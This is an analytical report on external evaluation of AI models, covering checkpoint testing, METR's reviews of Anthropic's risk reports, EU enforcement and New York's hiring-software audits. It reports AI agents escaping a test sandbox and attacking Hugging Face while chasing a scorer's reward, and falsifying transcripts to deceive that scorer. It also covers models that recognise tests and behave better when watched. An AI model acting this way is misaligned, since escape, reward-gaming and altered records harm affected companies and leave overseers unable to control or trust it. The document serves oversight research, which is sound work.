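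Evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model on them (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). In the cheapest form of checkpoint evaluation, the developer receives the tests and runs them itself, so the questions do not stay private. If it runs the same tests on every checkpoint, it can repeatedly adjust the training until the results improve.

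Apollo expects little delay, since assessors would work while training continued. Tests before release happen while the developer is waiting to launch, so every extra day is expensive. However, frequent testing produces false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a sound model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, applying it to 50 checkpoints gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Stopping a large training run for each alarm would be very costly, and staff who learn to expect false alarms may ignore a real one.

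Each test of an agent gives it another chance to escape. Inspecting training data and reviewing past decisions don't carry that risk, which is a reason to start with them where the developer can protect its secrets. Apollo thinks developers would accept process reviews more easily than data inspections, but admits that nobody yet knows how much correction during training is too much. Apollo also plans to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard.

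The check before release is still just as important. The attack on Hugging Face seriously harmed one company and affected several others. The flattering version of GPT-4o went into a product with hundreds of millions of users, and at that scale even very rare failures happen daily.

The checks at release are already under strain. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days with a new model, when they used to get weeks. Several groups may have to share one capped connection, which rules out large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access, so they "have to stay on their good side". If assessments during training drew on the same few experts, the checks at release could become even less thorough.

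The British government's AI Security Institute suggests tying tests to changes in risk. Under its scheme, evaluators would test a model when it overtook the best previous model during training or use, when its developer gave it new tools, and when outside research gave users new ways to draw abilities out of it. This resembles reviewing a spreadsheet after each structural change, except that some of the changes happen outside the developer. The scheme would have covered a very capable research prototype even if no release was planned. But it depends on noticing the rise in ability soon enough, and OpenAI was measuring ability when its agents escaped.

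### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and to behave differently as a result. A deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless in an evaluation and then behave harmfully in use, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May. Testing more checkpoints would not help much if the model recognised each test.

Researchers can look for test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning and counting how often it mentions a test or a grader. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of such mentions rose from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the file containing the grading program. This count misses any model that recognises a test without writing so, and the rate depends on how artificial the tests look, so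 the true figure could be much higher or lower elsewhere.

To learn whether awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and keep the task the same, because counting mentions of testing does not show this. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. Some of the good behaviour in ordinary tests therefore seems to have been due to awareness of the test.

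How much this weakens a clean result depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a checker runs 300 tests without a failure, and the model always behaves well when it knows it is being tested. Only the unrecognised tests then say anything about its behaviour in use:

| Tests the model recognises | Informative tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0% |
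| 20% | 240 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

At the level Hobbhahn reported, the loss would be small. If the model recognised 90% of tests, the checker would need 3,000 clean tests to get the bound back to 1%, and if it recognised every test, no number would be enough. The checker doesn't know which row applies. The most important tests may also be the easiest to recognise, because they present situations that rarely arise in ordinary use, such as a chance for the model to steal its own weights.

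The breach suggests that models do not always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents at OpenAI knew that they were working on a benchmark, and some had read the paper that described it. They kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answers, partly because of their reasoning about the scorer. Models that behave better under test and the agents in the breach both seem to have adapted to what they expected a grader to reward. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that the kind of reinforcement learning developers use in production makes models more inclined to seek reward in this way. A grader that rewards only the right answer may therefore encourage worse behaviour than one that also examines how the model reached it, and OpenAI says it is training its models with more graders of the second kind.

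The agents also falsified some of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications were small, and where agents explained them, the stated purpose was always to deceive the automatic scorer rather than a person. But investigators rely on the same transcripts, so they had to consider whether the system they were checking had altered its own record.

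A dishonest builder could add a spreadsheet formula that gives correct results only for the inputs an auditor is likely to try, but the auditor could find it by reading the formulas. A model can learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal this to an auditor. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators more access, including to the model's internals. Testers can also make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real conversations, as OpenAI does in its simulations, although it is harder to build a convincing test for an agent that needs tools than for one that only answers questions.

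### Does European law cover testing?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate and limit the dangers. On 2 August 2026, three weeks after the breach, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests cover external evaluation, monitoring and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, according to its page on the panel (European Commission).

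On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc notes that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies may have a strong defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during testing, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented them as a test of the law's limits. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Bot Mutiny's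 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report, including these remarks and the Commission's reply.

An unnamed Commission official accepted that the office would not police testing as such, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol may help the Commission's argument. It played a smaller role in the attack than the prototype, but Fortune (2026) notes that it came out the same month. The exemption is easier to claim for a prototype that nobody outside OpenAI could use than for a model already on sale or about to be.

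If Scannell is right, a developer can test a dangerous agent without any duty under the Act to have someone check the sandbox first. The official's reading gives developers a reason to be careful, since an escape could lead to a fine, but the law would apply only after the harm had been done. Bloomberg's sources mentioned another possibility, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That would come closest to a check before first use, because a developer can assess the risks of a test before starting it, but it is also the hardest reading to reconcile with the exemption for research.

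## METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has voluntarily let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, check its work several times. METR mainly checks Anthropic's risk reports, the company's written arguments about how dangerous its models are. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of these reports and a longer assessment of its own. It found a fair number of errors, and Anthropic corrected many of them, because an error in a written argument can be traced to a particular sentence or figure, much as a formula error can be traced to a spreadsheet cell. The reviews did much less to test the models themselves.

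### The checklist of October 2025

In its first report of this kind, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its argument relied on the general claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

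METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the check worked. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft, with the passages it planned to remove from the public version. It also shared a critique by its own staff and some internal test data. METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of facts that METR had to assume in order to judge the argument and that only the developer could know. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. These were some of the assumptions:

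- Nobody had trained the model to silently hide an ability relevant to the risk.
- Training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
- The model had not been seen deliberately doing badly in tests at any point in training.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.

Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To guard against false answers, METR asked for Anthropic's employees to be allowed to read them, and got permission to interview employees who had not yet read them. By the time the review came out, METR had conducted one interview and found no substantial inconsistency, but one employee can confirm only a small part of Anthropic's answers.

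The checklist exposed at least one error. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can hide bad intentions without removing them, as Apollo later warned. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have discovered this by reading the draft and relied on Anthropic's staff to investigate. METR also received estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, with an explanation of the method, but could not verify the figures directly.

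METR graded 16 claims for analytical rigour (whether the reasoning supported the claim) and for adequacy of information (whether the evidence was clear and had no easily filled gaps). A grade of "sufficient" meant minor issues at most. "Non-critical" meant at least one significant issue that did not much affect the report's main conclusion, and "critical" meant an issue serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR separately stated whether it agreed with each claim, because a claim can be true even when the argument for it is poor.

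For rigour, METR graded 13 of the 16 claims "sufficient" and three "non-critical". For information, it graded 12 "sufficient" and three "non-critical", and did not grade one. No claim received a "critical" grade. METR agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals.

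An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23, either by changing the report or by giving METR a satisfactory explanation. That is a good result for two months of correspondence. But the count doesn't show how many issues METR missed, and no one seems to have tested reviewers of risk reports by planting faults for them to find.

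Two of METR's three significant issues were that Opus 4 could have misaligned goals without ever writing about them, and that it might recognise tests without reasoning about it in writing, which would weaken the alignment tests that Anthropic relied on. The third was that Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR also considered Anthropic's auditing games weak support for the report. Auditors caught the behaviours planted in Marks and colleagues' game, but those were broad, common and surprising, and METR was worried about subtler ones.

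METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had given no cause for alarm. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication and made no changes. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

### A miscounted answer and a weak argument

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. METR read five passages that were missing from the public text and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

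The review of 8 May was much more critical. It covered a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Anthropic considered the risk very low, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that assessment. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results.

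METR also found an omission. The report covered AI taking over research completely, but not AI greatly speeding up research before then, which could also be dangerous. Spreadsheet inspectors rarely find omissions, but METR's reviewers study the same risk themselves and probably had their own idea of what the argument should contain.

METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The report's argument was wrong but its conclusion was about right, like a spreadsheet with a faulty formula and a roughly correct total. A reviewer can find the faulty argument by checking the document, but needs outside evidence to establish that the conclusion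 is about right.

METR again published two reviews because it expected Anthropic to update the public report. It recommended that readers use the review of the original text. This practice is useful because readers who see only a corrected document can't tell how good the developer's work was before someone checked it.

### The August report and eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed two sections on different terms.

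Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions. A reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously even if it is never used. The veto also prevents readers from judging the whole series of reviews, since a vetoed one would never appear.

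The other section concerned AI that speeds up AI research, a possibility METR had found missing from the February report. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days, compared with three to five for each of the energy company's spreadsheets. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. They also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. METR used most of them to analyse the data.

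METR published two documents on 5 November. In one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one.

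The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. METR's main figure is that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

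METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, while other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR sensibly gave this estimate very little weight, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait weeks for a training run.

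### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it knew. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors as meaning that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

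The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

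The public sentence was correct, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would probably have taken it to mean about 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible. Changing a few words would fix this, but only someone with both versions could have found the problem.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and the policy and thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold, based on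 what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

METR's doubling and Anthropic's factor of two measure slightly different things. METR compared the present pace with an earlier one, while the August report compared research with AI to research without it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so its total effect could be larger. The estimates are too uncertain to settle whether the factor is just above or just below two, and it is more useful for a reviewer to say so than to choose a side.

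### Errors that a reader can correct

Most of the faults METR found in the reports would look familiar to a spreadsheet inspector:

| Fault in a risk report | Similar spreadsheet error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A missing survey answer counted as a "no" | Slip in entering data | Recount |
| Success of simple attacks on the model's safeguards used as evidence that it is unreliable at complex tasks | Wrong formula | Drop the inference or support it |
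| No account of how the difficulty of sabotage was judged | Undocumented input | Explain the judgement |
| No allowance for faster research before full automation | Omission | Add the missing case |
| "Not yet by a factor of 2" for an estimate just below two | Misleading label | Give the estimate and its range |

In each case METR could point to the passage, Anthropic could change it, and anyone with the new text could confirm the change, all without sampling the model's answers. This is close to what Pryor calls reviewing a spreadsheet. It works on both spreadsheets and risk reports because people wrote them step by step and reviewers can still read the steps.

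Such a review is useful even if nobody tests the model, because developers use these reports to justify their decisions, and an error in the reasoning can lead to a wrong decision even when the model was measured correctly. The reviews also improved what Anthropic disclosed. In 2025, for example, METR recommended that the public report summarise how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models, and the final version included that summary.

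Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among its policy changes. METR had criticised the February report for considering only full automation. This criticism may not have led to the change, since Anthropic's own staff were watching the same trend.

### What the reviews left untested

A risk report can be well reasoned and still rest on a false claim about the model. Anthropic's 2025 report would have been just as well reasoned if Opus 4 had behaved well in the alignment tests only because it recognised them. METR raised this possibility and could not rule it out by reading alone. It recommended further experiments, such as training the model to recognise tests to find out how good it could become at it, and trying the company's monitors on models with planted faults.

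Even in November, METR worked from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The benchmark scores behind the estimate were therefore Anthropic's, and any fault in how the company ran its tests would have affected the estimate. The assessment also would not have revealed failure rates, such as how often one of these models lies to its users or leaves its sandbox.

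METR (2026) did run some tests in another piece of work for Anthropic, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. It had access to the model for 10 business days, could see its reasoning, and tried it on a small number of research tasks. But here too, METR's assessment rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

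A review of documents also can't establish that a safeguard is switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on a large set of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web puts the number at 133 million. This was outside the sections METR reviewed, so METR is not at fault, but it shows how long a safeguard can exist on paper without working in practice. Someone could have found the gap in minutes by sending the system a forbidden request through the contractors' route.

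The reviews also came too late to count as validation before first use. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and METR's review appeared in October. METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report came out 97 and 113 days after 15 July, the last day the report covered. By then Anthropic was already using newer models internally. Repeating the review every few months let METR return to an omission it had found in May and examine it properly in November. This is an advantage of using the same evaluator again, though an evaluator who returns often may also become more reluctant to offend.

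### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on that problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit yearly reports from outside environmental auditors, whom the plants chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. Auditors were assigned to these plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

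Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. The auditors in Gujarat also competed for cheap, routine work, and a plant could easily replace one who reported the truth. METR is a small, well-known organisation whose reputation depends on being believed, and its errors would embarrass it more. It would be unfair to assume that it skews its results as those auditors did. But the experiment shows how badly an audit can fail, even when everyone follows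 the procedure, if the client controls the auditor's income.

METR has dealt with part of this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. With that much money from elsewhere, METR can afford to lose Anthropic's free tokens.

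METR depends on Anthropic for access, because Anthropic invited it, decided what it could see and could turn down individual requests. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. In Gujarat, the regulator's side assigned the auditors, but nobody assigned METR to Anthropic, so a developer that disliked METR's findings could look for another evaluator.

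Recruitment also links the two organisations. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure was the right response, but such cases will probably recur because few people have the skills for this work and the developers pay well.

METR's record so far doesn't suggest capture. In May it publicly judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it criticised the wording of the August report while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it seems to have followed the evidence. But this record covers one evaluator and a developer that chose to invite criticism, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if every developer had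 to have an evaluator and could choose the most agreeable one.

### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

On 15 October, near the end of METR's eleven weeks, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, and they could use internal tools nearly as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. METR would publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic gave up the right to veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept the right to require the redaction of certain sensitive findings.

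Anthropic also says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. They should be independent, meaning they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition well. The operational condition is harder to judge for a team that uses the developer's computers, offices and models, and no embedded evaluator could meet it in full.

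SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. Accenture has more at stake commercially. In December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Claude to business customers and train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. A consultancy that earns money from a product has a reason to avoid damaging the product's reputation, even if nobody pays it for the evaluation. Separate teams and a fixed fee from a third party would reduce the problem. Gujarat's experience suggests also having someone else repeat part of Accenture's evaluation.

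### Who can check the checker

Readers of METR's November assessment can't recheck its findings the way engineers in Gujarat could remeasure a chimney, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

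Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but gave the same reason for them and added that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern about speeding up others is serious, because a public explanation of how to accelerate AI research would increase the risk that METR was assessing. But it could also justify withholding anything a competitor might like to know, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous to publish and how much is only commercially valuable.

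Brinsa complains that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while "Anthropic kept control of the evidence". METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This reliance is a bigger problem because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them. One honest reader would be enough if the evidence were a single clear figure, but a second might interpret this evidence differently.

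METR has some protection against misleading redactions because it may disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. In 2025 it also assessed what the redactions covered, whether Anthropic's reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. It found them small and reasonable. The updated review of May 2026 contains no such assessment. Anthropic's February report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that it did not include. A company can therefore reduce its redactions by writing less, and METR did not review whether leaving out the evidence in this case was appropriate.

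Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying and auditing is premature until companies make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A spreadsheet auditor knows what a sum is supposed to do, but METR often has to decide what would count as good evidence before it can judge whether Anthropic has any. If evaluators do this in private, nobody else can improve on their methods.

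Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions in exchange for getting the assessment at all, but he thinks Congress should see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. A less confrontational remedy would be to give a second evaluator the same unredacted evidence, under the same duty of confidentiality, without first showing it METR's conclusions. The public would still not see the evidence, but it would learn whether two independent evaluators had reached the same result. The second evaluator could also rerun a random sample of Anthropic's benchmark tests, as the engineers in Gujarat returned to some of the chimneys.

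## Yearly audits in law and what follows from a finding

METR examined Anthropic's work at Anthropic's invitation, but two American laws make outside checks compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that employers must have certain hiring software audited before they use it and every year afterwards. This is nearly the same as the energy company's rule for spreadsheets. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the companies that build the largest AI models. Few employers have published audits under the New York law, and neither law obliges a company to do what its auditor recommends.

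### New York's rule for hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank applicants before anyone reads their applications. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) makes it unlawful to use such an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law exempts tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters, but only if they neither support employment decisions nor materially affect people.

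The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) works through an example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is

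43.6% / 51.7% = 0.84

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't show that a tool treats groups alike. In the department's example, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between white and Black applicants less than 1% of the time.

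A single decision can push a small group's ratio below 0.8. The tool in the example selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary explains why and gives the group's numbers. Those 17 women were under 1% of the applicants, so an auditor could have omitted their ratio. The exemption makes statistical sense, but it gives the smallest minorities less protection than larger groups.

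The audit also does not have to test whether the tool picks people who do the job well. A program that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large group.

Before first use, an employer has no records of its own to audit, so the department allows it to rely on an audit of other employers' data, or on test data if there is too little real data. According to the department's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), there are no requirements for test data, and the other employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of job. The sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals because their patients differed, and a hiring tool's impact ratios could vary between employers for the same reason. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a shared audit only if it contributes its own data.

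An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor's choice of access matters less for impact ratios, because Goyal and colleagues found that seeing inside a model hardly helps an auditor estimate how differently it treats two groups.

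### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched employers' websites for the documents the law requires. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and follow-up emails revealed two audits they had missed.

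We can't conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many used a tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an investigator who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one. The employer may have no such software, have decided that its software falls outside the law, have never heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish.

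That decision is easy to reach under the department's rules. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies to an employer that bases 60% of each applicant's grade on a program's score and 40% on a recruiter's rating. A second employer that uses the same program but weights the two equally needs no audit, as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule the recruiter. Yet the program may treat the second employer's applicants just as unfairly.

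Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them, and some were probably right. Another employer had stopped using such software for jobs in New York because of the law, but nobody knows whether the people who took over the screening were fairer than the software.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. The law does not forbid a low impact ratio, but an applicant could use one as evidence in a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day), and a suit could cost much more. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with impact ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and Wright and colleagues could not establish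 why.

The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Auditors had left out another fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small.

This evidence comes from the law's first months and from employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates, so compliance may be different at other employers and may have improved since. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) likewise reports only nineteen published audits in the first six months. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) still said the law appeared too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

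### An audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught 6% of them, while a person inspecting a spreadsheet catches about 60% of its errors. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

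Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that sells such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, so it was checking companies that had at least tried to comply and leaving out those that had posted nothing.

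Otherwise the department mostly waited for complaints, and few came. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them are also unlikely to complain. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power and rarely used it.

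The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of published audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations that don't rely on complaints, or to investigate the 17 cases fully. Better reviews will therefore still miss most employers that publish nothing. The department may still become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff.

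### Illinois and the largest developers

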